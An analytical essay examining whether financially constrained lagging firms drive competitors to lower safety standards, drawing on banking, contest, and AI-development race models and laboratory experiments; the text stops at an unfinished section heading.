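# How lagging firms can lower an industry's safety standards, and whether AI developers follow the pattern

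## The claim, its terms and what would count as evidence

Companies compete on price and quality and, less visibly, on how much care they take, such as how thoroughly they test a drug, how much they record about their users, or how sure they are that a borrower can repay. Economists and writers on technology policy have offered several accounts of how competition can reduce that care. In one account, a firm that has fallen behind takes risks the market leader does not need to take, the leader follows, and the weaker firm's circumstances end up setting the standard for everyone.

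Suppose two companies sell home security cameras. The larger one makes a good profit on each camera and has no reason to do more with customers' recordings than store them. The smaller one has higher costs and a loan to repay, and it loses money on every sale. It starts selling data from the recordings to outside firms, uses the income to cut its price, and begins to win customers. The larger company can now go on as before and lose some business, or it can sell data too.

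### Three links

The claim has three links, and each needs its own evidence.

1. Constraint: the lagging firm lacks a structural advantage, so it has to find some other way to survive or keep its funding.
2. Risk-taking: that constraint leads it to adopt a riskier practice.
3. Matching: other firms adopt the practice because the lagging firm has done so, and the safety floor falls.

If the smaller camera company sells recordings, and its accounts show that it did so because of the loan, that establishes the constraint and the risk-taking but not matching. The smaller company's customers are worse off, but the larger company's customers lose nothing until the larger company changes what it does. The sale alone would not prove the constraint, since the smaller company's managers may simply be careless.

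The *leader* here means the firm ahead on the measure that matters in its market, such as market share, revenue or technical capability. The choice of measure can change which firm counts as the leader, because the company with the most users may not have the best product. A *lagging firm* is any competitor behind the leader on that measure, including new entrants and older firms that have lost ground.

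A *structural advantage* is something lasting that lets a firm earn money or stay ahead without the risky practice, such as a profitable core product, cheap capital or control of distribution. *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (Shleifer, 2004) argues that protesters can persuade Nike to stop using child labour because Nike earns extra profit from its name, and that moral pressure can slow commercialisation at the richest universities because they have endowments. Competitors without such income have much less room to give way. A *business constraint* is what a firm must do to survive or keep its funding because it lacks a structural advantage.

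*Charter value*, the future profits a firm loses if it fails, is one way to measure the difference. Suppose a gamble pays 50 but carries a one-in-ten chance of ruin. A firm that expects future profits of 1,000 should decline, because its average loss of 100 exceeds the gain of 50. A firm that expects only 200 has an average loss of 20, so the gamble looks attractive.

The *safety floor* is the lowest level of protection for users or third parties that competitors in an industry provide in practice. A single firm that drops below its competitors is an exception, and its practice becomes the floor only when others adopt it. *Matching* means adopting a rival's riskier practice because the rival has adopted it. A *public minimum standard* is a level of protection that law or a regulator enforces on every firm. The floor can be well above the public minimum, and competition can then lower it as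 far as that minimum without any firm breaking the law.

A *frontier AI developer* is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current capability. A *safety framework* is a document in which such a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), one such framework, contains a version of the claim examined here, that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". *Marginal risk* is the risk a model adds to what rivals' models already pose, as opposed to its total risk. A model's marginal risk can therefore fall when a rival releases a dangerous model, even though the first model has not changed.

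### When a leader would match

If the larger camera company has 100 customers and a margin of 10 on each, its profit is 1,000. The rival's cheaper camera would take 15 of those customers, so not matching it would cost the leader 15 × 10 = 150. Matching would keep all 100 customers but add expected liability (the chance of a lawsuit or fine multiplied by its size) and the cost of lost trust. If the leader cares only about profit, it matches when those added costs total less than 150.

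| Cost of matching | Profit if the leader holds out | Profit if the leader matches | Leader's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 850 | 900 | Match |
| 125 | 850 | 875 | Match |
| 150 | 850 | 850 | Either |
| 175 | 850 | 825 | Hold out |
| 200 | 850 | 800 | Hold out |

In every row, the rival has the same loan, sells the same data and threatens to take the same 15 customers, but the leader follows it when the cost is 100 and ignores it when the cost is 200. Even good evidence about the lagging firm is therefore not enough to establish what the leader will do.

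The cost of matching depends on customers, courts and regulators. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, list market forces, liability law and regulation as the usual reasons for a company to invest in safety, and explain how each can fail. Customers who cannot tell a safe product from an unsafe one will not punish the unsafe one. Harm to people who never bought the product, such as a neighbour whom the camera films, costs the company little unless a court or regulator makes it pay. But if a regulator fined data-selling camera companies 400 and caught one in four, the expected cost of matching would rise by 100, enough to move the leader from the top row of the table to the bottom.

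A firm's size also affects whether a risky practice is profitable. Suppose a company loses 2 in liability and lost trust for each customer whose recordings it sells. The leader, with 100 customers, would lose 200 to save 150, so it does not sell them. A rival that grows from 20 customers to 35 loses 70 but, at the same margin of 10, gains 150. The small firm profits from the practice even without a loan or funding crisis, so its risk-taking is weak evidence of a constraint unless something else, such as its accounts, also suggests one.

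Owners may also care about more than profit. Shleifer treats ethical conduct as something owners buy more of when they are richer. If matching costs 100 and the leader's owner would give up another 75 to avoid selling recordings, the total of 175 exceeds the 150 gained by matching, and the company holds out. If price-cutting then reduces profits until the owner would give up only 40, the total falls to 140 and the company matches. A leader can thus resist at first and follow later, so a short period of observation is a poor guide to whether it will eventually match.

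This arithmetic assumes that the leader knows the numbers. A real company has to guess how many customers it would lose, and may match its rival's lower standards because it fears a loss that would not have happened.

### Four patterns that resemble the claim

The claim most closely resembles the general race to the bottom. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines this as competition that drives actors to reduce safety precautions, quality standards or oversight step by step to gain an advantage. The definition does not depend on who is ahead. Likewise, any firm could start the race in Shleifer's account of child labour, where one firm hires children and cuts its prices, and its competitors must hire children too or go out of business. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes AI companies in similar terms. One company cuts its safety testing and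 the others come under pressure to match it, until all of them invest less in safety than they would prefer while their relative positions stay much the same.

The lagging-firm claim adds that the first firm to cut corners was behind, and that it cut them because it was behind. The general accounts do consider position at one point, where Askell and her co-authors note that in a race with no finishing line, the larger a front-runner's lead over the company in second place, the less incentive it has to trade safety for speed. That supports the idea that a leader with a large lead can be more cautious. But a leader with a narrow lead also has a reason to cut corners, so the company in second place will not necessarily do so first.

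A leader can also lower its standards because it dominates. If every other camera company has closed, the leader can sell customers' recordings without losing the customers who object. The cause is a lack of competition, so stronger rivals would be a remedy, whereas the lagging-firm claim blames desperate rivals. From outside, this may still look like the leader matching a rival, particularly if a small one once sold recordings too. It helps to know when each firm lowered its standards, and whether the leader still stood to lose customers when it did so.

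Sometimes the challenger is the safer firm. The smaller camera company might have won its 15 customers by promising that recordings would never leave the customer's home. The leader would face the same loss of 150 and might copy the promise, which would raise the industry's minimum safety standard. Askell and her co-authors write that this requires customers who want safer products, have accurate information about them and act on it. A firm with a loan to repay could either lower or raise its safety standards to compete, so a constraint alone does not predict which a lagging firm will do.

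In the last pattern, one firm cheats and its rivals don't copy it, because the practice would cost them too much, because regulators punish it quickly, or because they never find out about it. Such cases lack the matching by rivals that the claim requires, though they can look like strong support because they often involve a struggling firm and obvious harm.

### What each kind of evidence can show

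A formal model shows what follows from a set of assumptions. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), for instance, models two firms that each choose how fast to develop a technology while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. When the more advanced firm's capability gets ahead of safety, both firms face a chance of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The model has two main patterns. If the assumed danger is low, only the pattern in which both firms race is stable. If it is high, only the more cautious pattern is stable, in which a leader far enough ahead of safety pauses. At intermediate levels either can occur, and the model does not determine which. The model also assumes that risk depends only on the more advanced firm, so a firm that is behind can race without adding any danger until it catches up. That may be reasonable for some technologies,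 but it would be wrong for the camera companies, where the smaller one endangers its own customers from the first day. A model like this can show that a leader's restraint makes sense under stated conditions, but finding out whether an industry meets those conditions requires observation.

In a laboratory, an experimenter can change whether a player is behind while holding everything else constant, then do the same with the opponent's behaviour, and so test risk-taking and matching separately. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), for example, participants chose between safe and unsafe development while competing against an opponent. Applying such results to companies is difficult. In *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, Levitt and List (2007) name five things besides money that affect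 behaviour in the laboratory and may differ outside it: moral considerations, scrutiny by others, the context of the decision, who chooses to take part, and the size of the stakes. People tend to behave better when they know a researcher is watching, which could make an experiment understate risk-taking. Small stakes could make it overstate risk-taking, because nobody in a laboratory goes bankrupt or to prison. Participants also usually have little experience of the game and cannot ask anyone for advice, whereas a company has lawyers and a board.

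Statistical studies cover real firms, often thousands of them, and can show whether firms that are behind break rules more often, but they have more trouble showing why. Nobody can observe the same firm both behind and ahead at the same moment, and bad management might cause a firm both to fall behind and to break rules. Showing that firms match one another's behaviour is harder still. Members of a group may behave alike because they influence one another or because they face the same circumstances, and observing their behaviour does not by itself reveal which. Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, calls this the reflection problem and compares it to watching a person and a mirror image move together without knowing any optics.

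A linear model from *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (Manski 1991) illustrates this. Suppose falling prices put a pressure of 10 on every firm in an industry. In one industry, the firms ignore each other, and each takes risks equal to twice the pressure, or 20. In another, each firm takes risks equal to the pressure plus half the industry average. The average there is also 20, because 10 plus half of 20 is 20. A researcher who sees only the pressure and the risk-taking cannot tell these industries apart. The difference matters a great deal to a regulator, because restraining one firm would make the others safer in the second industry but not in the first. The most useful data come from events that directly affect only one firm, such as the failure of its main lender. If its rivals then change their conduct, shared circumstances are a less likely explanation.

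Case histories can provide better evidence of motive. James Mahoney, in an article in *Sociological Methods and Research*, describes process tracing, a method that uses detailed observations from a single case to help establish that an initial event and a later outcome both occurred, and that the first caused the second. For matching, the initial event is the lagging firm's risky practice and the outcome is the leader's adoption of it. If the leader adopted the practice first, it was probably not matching, though it may have heard of the rival's plans. An internal memo in which the leader's executives give the rival's practice as their reason would be much stronger evidence than timing. Evaluators call this a "smoking gun" test. According to the guidance site BetterEvaluation, passing one strongly supports an explanation without conclusively ruling out others, while failing one weakens the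 explanation without eliminating it. A memo may be missing only because nobody wrote the reason down.

Executives' public statements deserve less weight than what they wrote privately at the time, because a leading firm that wanted to lower its standards anyway has good reason to blame a competitor. Case histories are also a skewed sample, because journalists, courts and historians write far more about practices that spread and did harm than about cases where a struggling firm lowered its standards and its rivals did not follow.

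## Formal models of firms that are behind and of rivals that follow them

Limited liability can give a company in trouble a reason to gamble even if it has no competitors. Under this legal rule, a company's owners can lose what they put into it but don't have to pay its remaining debts themselves.

### Debts, future profits and the appetite for risk

Suppose a company can invest its assets in two ways. The safe investment returns 102 for certain. The risky one returns 120 or 70 with equal chance, an average of 95, so it is the worse investment by 7.

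If the company owes 98, the safe investment leaves its owners with 4. The risky one leaves them with 22 half the time and nothing the other half, when the creditors take the 70 it returns and lose the remaining 28. The owners get an average of 11 from the risky investment, so they prefer it. If the same company owes only 60, it can repay its creditors in full even if the risky investment fails. Its owners keep 42 from the safe investment and either 60 or 10 from the risky one, an average of 35, so they choose the safe one.

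A high enough charter value can reverse the indebted company's choice. If the charter value is V, the safe investment is worth 4 + V to the owners and the risky one is worth 11 + V/2, because the company survives the risky investment only half the time. The owners prefer the safe investment when V exceeds 14.

Whether a firm gambles depends on its debt and its prospects, so being behind matters only to the extent that lagging firms owe more or expect less from the future. A market leader that owes 98 and has poor prospects would gamble, but a lagging firm that owes 60 would not.

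The lenders who lose money in the example at least chose to lend. But limited liability also caps what a company pays when it harms its users or strangers. Suppose that skipping a safety test saves 3 and adds a one-in-a-hundred chance of doing 1,000 of damage. A company worth 2,000 would have to pay for all the damage, an average cost of 10, so it runs the test. A company worth 100 can lose no more than 100, an average cost of 1, so it skips the test. Wealth makes a company more careful about harms it could pay for, but has much less effect when the harm would far exceed its means. If the possible damage were a million and the test cost 30, both companies would skip it, because even the richer one could lose only 2,000, an average cost of 20.

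Economists have applied this reasoning most thoroughly to banks. Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000), in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*, model banks that compete for deposits by offering higher interest and then choose between a prudent investment and a gamble. The government insures the deposits, so depositors have no reason to avoid a bank that gambles.

Suppose the company in the earlier example is a bank that can earn its margin again every year, and its owners value next year's profit at nine-tenths of this year's. While the bank owes its depositors 98, its margin is 4 and its future profits are worth 36, which is above the 14 needed to keep the owners prudent. If rivals bid up interest rates until the bank owes 101, its margin falls to 1 and its future profits to 9. The gamble also becomes more tempting, so the owners would now need future profits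 of more than 17 to stay prudent, and the bank gambles.

A gambling bank can also outbid a prudent one for deposits. It can promise depositors anything up to 120 and still leave its owners something in a good year, while a prudent bank can't promise more than 102. Prudent banks then have to raise their rates or lose deposits, and either way their charter value falls. One bank's risk-taking can spread this way without any banker setting out to copy it.

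Hellmann and his co-authors argue that requiring owners to put in more of their own money helps because it gives them more to lose. But capital is more expensive than deposits, so the requirement also reduces the future profits that encourage prudence. They therefore favour adding a ceiling on deposit rates. The banks in their model are identical, and competition lowers all their profits at once. The model supports the idea that low profits lead banks to take risks, but it has no lagging bank for the others to follow.

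Boyd and De Nicolò (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, reply that banks also compete to lend, and that borrowers have limited liability too. Suppose the company with the two investments now borrows from a bank. Its owners choose the safe investment as long as the company owes no more than 84. A bank with no competitors might still require a repayment of 100. The company then chooses the risky investment, and the bank collects either 100 or 70, an average of 85, which is slightly more than the 84 it could have collected safely. If a second bank competes by offering the same loan for a repayment of 80, the first has to match it. The company then goes back to the safe investment, which makes both the company and the bank safer.

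So we can't determine from theory alone whether more competition makes banks riskier. The answer depends on whether the main effect of competition is to cut banks' profits or to lower their borrowers' interest costs, which has to be measured with data on actual banks.

### Contests in which the player behind wants a gamble

A firm with no debts can still want risk if the rewards go mainly to whoever is ahead. Suppose a firm is 3 points behind with one round to play, and its rival will gain 1 point. A cautious move also gains 1 point, so the firm stays behind and loses. A bold move gains 5 points or loses 3 with equal chance. Its average gain is also 1 point, but it gives the firm an even chance of finishing ahead. The leader has reason to be cautious, because against a cautious rival a cautious move guarantees a win, while a bold one wins only half the time.

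Cabral and Anderson (2004), in *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, prove a general version. In their model, two players can change how much the gap between them fluctuates but not its average movement, and the rewards for being ahead have an upper limit. Patient players take risks when they are far enough behind and play safe when they are far enough ahead, which is good support for the risk-taking link. But they also give a condition under which both players take risks when neither is far ahead. A leader in a close contest may therefore take risks for its own reasons, and an observer could easily mistake this for matching the lagging firm.

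An earlier paper by Cabral, *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (2000), bears more directly on whether leaders copy. It models two firms that each have a fixed research budget and must choose between two lines of research. If both choose the same line, they succeed or fail together and the gap between them stays the same, but if they choose different lines, either may gain on the other. A leader that is far enough ahead has less to gain from extending its lead than to lose from being caught, so it prefers to be on the same line as its rival, while the lagging firm prefers to be on a different one.

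The leader may even prefer to copy a rival that has chosen the worse line. Suppose the better line succeeds half the time and the worse one 45 per cent of the time, and the lagging firm has taken the worse one. If the leader takes the better line, its lead grows with probability 0.275 (it succeeds and the rival fails) and shrinks with probability 0.225 (it fails and the rival succeeds). If losing a step hurts the leader twice as much as gaining one helps, its expected loss is 0.45 and its expected gain is 0.275, so it does better to copy the rival and keep its lead for certain.

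In Cabral's own version, the firms choose at the same time, so the leader can't see what to copy. When the two lines are equally good, each firm chooses between them at random with equal odds. When one is slightly better, the leader takes it more than half the time and the lagging firm less than half. The lagging firm thus accepts worse odds to be different, and on average falls further behind. When one line is much better, both firms take it. Cabral compares this to a sailing race between two boats, where the leading boat covers the other by copying its course, but he warns that the leader's best strategy is much less clear with more than two boats.

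In both papers, risk means uncertainty about a firm's own progress, and neither includes harm to anyone outside the contest. The results apply to safety only when a firm's gamble also endangers others, as when it skips tests to launch early. A lagging firm could just as well gamble on an unproven but harmless design.

### When the runner-up limits the leader's safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a contest that endangers everyone, in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI.

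1. Each team has a capability, a number that chance sets anywhere between 0 and some maximum.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI.
4. The AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone.

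A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works. If a rival wins and the rival's AI works, the team gets 1 minus a number called *enmity*, which measures how much the team minds losing. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose that all teams know each other's capability, that the leader is 0.3 ahead of the second team, and that enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, the second team can win by choosing just under 0.5, since that makes up for the gap of 0.3. Winning this way is worth about 0.5 to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The second team therefore cuts its safety, and the leader has to respond. If the leader chooses 0.6 instead, the second team would have to go down to 0.3 to win. Winning would then be worth 0.3, the same as letting the leader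 win (0.6 × 0.5), so the second team would no longer have a reason to try.

In general, the second team gives up once the leader's safety is no higher than the gap divided by enmity. Here the gap is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, so the leader's safety is 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40 per cent. With a gap of 0.1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. With a gap of 0.5 or more, the leader can be completely safe.

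Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, though they mention that teams could differ. In the calculation above, only the second team's enmity matters, because the leader is working out how much safety it can adopt before the second team challenges it. Suppose the second team is a firm that would go bankrupt if it lost, and so has an enmity of 1. With the same gap of 0.3, the leader's safety falls to 0.3. If the second team instead has another profitable business and an enmity of only 0.3, the same leader can be completely safe. This small extension is about as close as a formal model comes to the claim that a weaker firm's circumstances set the standard for everyone.

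The model also has versions in which teams know less. A team that knows only its own capability chooses less safety the less capable it is. With two teams and an enmity of 1, its safety level is half its capability, capped at complete safety, so a team with a capability of 1 chooses 0.5 and one with 0.4 chooses 0.2. If teams don't even know their own capability, they all choose the same level. The chances of disaster below come from the paper's formulas, with enmity set to 1 and maximum capability set to 2.

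| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowing rivals' capabilities makes the race more dangerous here because a leader that sees a close rival cuts its safety, whereas a leader that doesn't know where its rivals stand may hope it is well ahead. At low enmity, though, Armstrong and colleagues find that the race can be safer when every team knows all teams' capabilities than when each knows only its own.

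In this model, the most capable team always wins, and only the winner's safety matters. A careless team that is behind can therefore cause harm only through the leader's response to it. These assumptions fit a race to a single invention better than they fit the camera companies.

### What copying does in a long race and a short one

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models the race as a series of rounds. Players who ignore safety move faster by some factor but may lose everything in a setback. Some players always play safe, some never do, and some start safe and then copy whatever their rival did in the previous round. No player starts behind, but the players who copy make this a model of how rivals match each other's safety choices.

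In one example, unsafe players move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones in a short race, and the final prize matters far more than anything earned on the way. If everyone is unsafe, they all reach the prize 1.5 times as fast but keep it only if there is no setback. This is worse than everyone being safe if the chance of a setback exceeds 1 − 1/1.5, or 33 per cent. But a lone safe player loses the whole prize to an unsafe one, so unsafe play still spreads if the chance of a setback is below 1 − 1/(3 × 1.5), or 78 per cent. Between 33 and 78 per cent, the players end up unsafe even though they would all do better if they were all safe.

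Adding the copiers to the short race leaves these thresholds unchanged, presumably because a copier starts safely and one slow round is enough to lose a race in which the winner takes nearly everything. In a very long race, where the income from each round matters more than the final prize, copying can help keep a population safe. If the chance of getting caught is low, copiers hold out against unsafe players over a wider range of conditions than players who are always safe do. An unsafe player gains less from cutting corners when its rival will do the same in the next round. A leader that would respond by cutting corners too can therefore deter a lagging firm from lowering its standards, which is close to the reverse of the claim.

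Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, use the same game but give some players many more competitors than others. Unsafe play becomes much less common when a few players have many competitors, but arranging the players on a regular grid makes almost no difference. The players differ only in how many competitors they have, and none starts ahead or behind.

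### The models of 2026

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model AI firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people.) In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed and the chance of disaster rises.

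They also find that, above a critical market size, firms race to reach AGI even though they expect to lose by reaching it. Suppose the first firm to reach AGI has an even chance of gaining 60, and otherwise there is a disaster in which everyone loses 100. That firm's expected loss is 20, but a firm that stays out while a rival builds AGI has an expected loss of 50, so it would rather build AGI itself. Dziuda gives this reasoning in words in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

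Giving each firm more resources always speeds up development, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on the same cutoff. According to UChicago News, extra resources are more likely to improve safety when there are few firms. This complicates the constraint link, because relieving a firm's shortage of money would not necessarily make it safer. But these results compare markets with more or fewer firms, and firms with more or less to spend. They don't depend on how far one firm is behind another, so they explain how safety can fall without showing that the firm behind lowers it first.

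In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model two firms deciding when to launch systems that may be unsafe. Each firm can launch now, or spend a period testing and launch later. The firm that launches first wins a larger share of the market, and a firm whose system turns out to be unsafe pays for only part of the harm. The systems are similar, so one firm's launch also reveals something about the other's system.

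Choi and his co-authors compare what the firms do with what would maximise their joint profits. If being first is valuable enough, both may launch too early. If private testing is poor, one or both may instead wait when launching would raise their joint profits, because each would like its rival to launch first and find out whether the technology is safe. As the chance that the technology is unsafe rises, the firms go from launching too early to holding back too much, and finally to a range where neither launches early and waiting maximises their joint profits.

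Choi and colleagues find that a rival's launch makes a firm keener to launch too when the firm can learn more from its own tests than from watching the rival. In some of these cases there are two stable outcomes, and in one of them both firms rush to launch, which the paper attributes to "fear of missing out". A leader that expects to learn a lot from a smaller firm's reckless launch therefore has a good reason to wait and watch. However, firms in this model gain a lead by launching first, so the results concern the fear of falling behind more than the behaviour of a firm that is already behind.

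In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model when two identical firms will stop advancing a technology. Each advances at the same speed until it stops for good, and going further risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. A firm that expects its rival to stand still continues as long as the extra profit outweighs the extra risk. For example, if another month would raise its profits by 3 per cent, it continues if that month adds a 2 per cent chance of disaster but stops if it adds a 4 per cent chance.

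If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point at which this comparison starts to favor stopping, because each knows that if it stops there, its rival will see this and want to stop too. If firms learn of each other's decisions slowly enough, both may race until disaster. They also race until disaster, whatever they would prefer, if each thinks the other is too likely to be a type that never stops. Learning faster can backfire for a while, because each firm then loses little by waiting for the other to stop first.

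This is consistent with the earlier finding that knowledge adds to the danger, because the two models concern different knowledge. In Armstrong's model the leader learns how close its rival is, while in *Racing to Ruin* each firm learns whether its rival has stopped. A regulator could in principle make public whether each firm has stopped and keep secret how close the firms are.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model a race in which one firm can be ahead and firms can pause and restart. Even in the cautious pattern, the firm behind races until it catches up, because slowing down would give the leader less reason to wait. The outcome therefore depends on what the leader expects to happen once the two are level.

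In one of their numerical examples, safety knowledge advances at half the top speed of development, and racing means going half a unit faster than safety allows. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1. If both firms race, each gains 2 − 1 = 1 per unit of extra speed, or 0.5 in all, so they can't sustain joint restraint when the danger (which the model also expresses as a rate) is below 0.5. If the rival will race regardless, a firm that holds back gives up the full 2 per unit, or 1 in all, so holding back alone is worth it only when the danger is above 1.

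The example sets the danger at 0.9, between the two cutoffs. The leader is exactly at the level that safety allows, and the other firm is some way behind. If the leader expects the other firm to hold back after catching up, it waits. If it expects that firm to keep racing, the leader races immediately, because racing is worth 0.3448 per unit of its current profits and waiting is worth 0.3396, a difference of about 1.5 per cent. The firm behind has no debts and no special need to win in this model. The leader gives up its restraint because of how it expects that firm to act, and its expectation could be wrong.

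Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that stops holding back can build a larger lead before its rival notices if it can hide a new system until release. At intermediate levels of danger, firms then keep holding back only if the delay before release is short. When the danger is high enough that a firm would hold back even against a rival that always races, the delay makes no difference.

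### How large each pressure might be

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to quantify the pressures. In the model, identical AI companies each decide how much computing power to spend on making their systems more capable. Going faster brings profits sooner and improves a company's chance of winning a prize for commercial leadership, but it adds to a risk of catastrophe that all the companies share. Gan calculates how much the risk would have to fall for a company to accept one more month of delay.

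In the main calibration with three companies, each company would require a cut of 8.3 per cent a month in the accumulated rate of danger, which is not quite the same as percentage points of probability. Of this, 0.25 comes from preferring profits sooner, and companies acting under a common rule would require only that much. Another 0.5 comes from each company counting only its own third of the danger it adds, and the remaining 7.5 comes from the contest for the prize.

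The 7.5 rests on an assumption rather than a measurement. Gan assumed that the companies would put half their computing power into this research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that result, so the contest had to account for whatever the other two pressures did not. The results also depend heavily on the assumed 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed. At that level, removing the contest first closes 91 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule, but removing it second closes only 39 per cent. If the chance is 25 per cent, the figures are 69 and 20 per cent.

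The more companies there are, the harder it is to get each one to slow down. The required cut in risk is 5.0 per cent a month with two companies, 8.3 with three and 10.6 with four, if the total danger at any given speed stays the same. One company slowing down alone has rather little effect. If one of three slows to the pace that would be best for all three together, its rivals reduce their research from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. If all three slowed to that pace, the chance would fall to 6 per cent. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also find that rivals slow down when one firm credibly commits to caution, but judging by Gan's figures, the effect may be modest.

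Gan notes that the model leaves out visible leads, but the model's formula for the prize can be applied to companies that are not level. A company one year behind two level rivals has a 17 per cent chance of winning the prize, and a company one year ahead of them has a 55 per cent chance. In the main calibration, the prize is worth three times the rest of a company's business. An extra month of speed then raises the value of either the lagging or the leading company by about 2.1 per cent, slightly less than the 2.5 per cent for level companies, so being behind gives a company no extra reason to hurry.

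That changes if the lagging company has no other business. Its whole value is then its chance of the prize, which an extra month raises by 6.2 per cent. A leader that still has its other business gains 2.1 per cent, as before. The lagging company therefore has about three times as much reason to hurry, because it lacks a structural advantage. If the leader had no other business either, it would gain 3.4 per cent from an extra month. These figures are only arithmetic on one assumed formula, but they separate the effect of rank from the effect of constraint, which the published models mostly don't do.

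### Competition that raises safety

In all the formal models of AI development discussed so far, safety is slow or expensive and customers have no influence over it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a more ordinary market, in which one company supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. When the language model gives bad advice, the agency's reputation suffers or it faces a penalty. Better safety training reduces these losses.

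A safer agency therefore has lower costs and takes business from the others. Suppose two agencies each make a profit of 40, and one cuts its costs per sale by a fifth through safety training. With plausible values in Tsoy's formulas, its profit before paying for the training rises to 64 and its rival's falls to 35. If the training costs 22, the agency that buys it still gains 2, but the two agencies' joint profit falls by 3. Competition leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit.

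The supplier of the model has a weaker incentive. Its safety work benefits every agency, but it has to bargain for a share of that benefit, so it may spend too little. Tsoy also assumes that the agencies start with the same costs, and leaves out catastrophic risks. The result applies to mistakes common enough for a business to notice and pay for. It shows that an agency of any rank has a reason to raise standards if it pays for its own accidents, but it can't show that a struggling agency would do so.

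### Conditions for the claim

A lagging firm has a special reason to take risks if it keeps the gains from a gamble while others bear much of the loss, or if it has little of value besides its chance of winning. Being behind is not enough by itself. For example, a firm that entered a market late but belongs to a rich parent company may have as much to lose as the leader.

The lagging firm also has to be close behind for the leader to follow it. In Armstrong's model, a distant rival has no effect on the leader's safety, however desperate it is. This counts against the simplest version of the claim, that the weakest firm in an industry lowers the safety standards of the rest, because the weakest firm is often the furthest behind. The firm to worry about has weak finances and a product nearly as good as the leader's. Such firms may be uncommon, since a good product usually brings in money, but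 they can exist where development is expensive and income comes late.

Even a close and desperate rival won't make the leader lower its safety standards if the danger is so great that the leader would hold back while the rival went ahead. The leader will also keep its standards if it can learn more by watching the rival's launch than it loses by being second, or if each firm pays for its own accidents and can win business by avoiding them. The leader may also lower its standards because it wrongly expects the rival never to stop, or keep them because it hasn't noticed what the rival is doing.

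In many of these models, safety can also be low when no firm is behind. Thin margins are enough in Hellmann's model of banking, and a large prize or a large number of firms is enough in the AI models with identical firms. If one of these causes explains an industry's low safety, rescuing its weakest firm would do little to raise safety and could lower it by keeping one more competitor in the market.

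In the models with a leader and a laggard (Cabral; Armstrong et al.; Fudenberg and Koh), the laggard has no debts or lender to satisfy, and the models with debts have no leader deciding whether to follow a laggard. Linking a firm's financial trouble to a lower standard for the whole industry requires combining the two kinds of model, as the example of the bankrupt second team does, and assuming that the firm's need for money makes it willing to accept more danger in order to win.

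## Laboratory experiments on falling behind and taking risks

In a typical contest experiment, two or more people compete for a prize by choosing between a safe option and a risky one. When two players choose at the same time, theory predicts that risk-taking depends on the size of any lead and on whether their gambles tend to succeed and fail together. If they do, a leader can have a good reason to copy a rival's gamble, as in Cabral's model of two lines of research. Nieken and Sliwka (2010) tested this theory on pairs of players in *Risk-taking tournaments* and found that most followed it quite well.

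### Rank, money and risk

Finance professionals take more risk when they are behind, even if being behind costs them nothing. *Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry* (Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel, 2018) tested 657 professionals and 432 students. An earlier draft with a smaller sample (Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel, 2016) describes the task. Professionals started with 90 euros and, in each of eight periods, divided their money between a safe asset that returned 1.5 per cent and a risky one that returned 3.6 per cent on average but often lost money. After each period, some saw an anonymous league table of their group of six.

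The ranking table didn't affect anyone's pay, yet it led professionals who were doing badly to take more risk. Students who were doing badly took more risk only when their pay depended on their rank. The managers of a rich company that has slipped to second place might therefore take risks that its finances don't require. If so, risk-taking by a lagging firm is weaker evidence of a business constraint than the formal models suggest.

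Krull, Pelster and Steinorth (2024) found that money affected risk-taking more than rank did. They ranked participants and gave lower-ranked people less money to invest. When rank depended on effort or skill, people in last place took 17.55 percentage points more risk than people in first place. In a further treatment, they gave out money independently of rank and found that most of this difference depended on how much money people had. A small budget is the closest these experiments come to a business constraint, so this result supports the constraint link.

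In the experiment with finance professionals, taking more risk was not necessarily a worse choice, because the risky asset returned more on average and nobody else lost money if it failed.

### An AI race with two players

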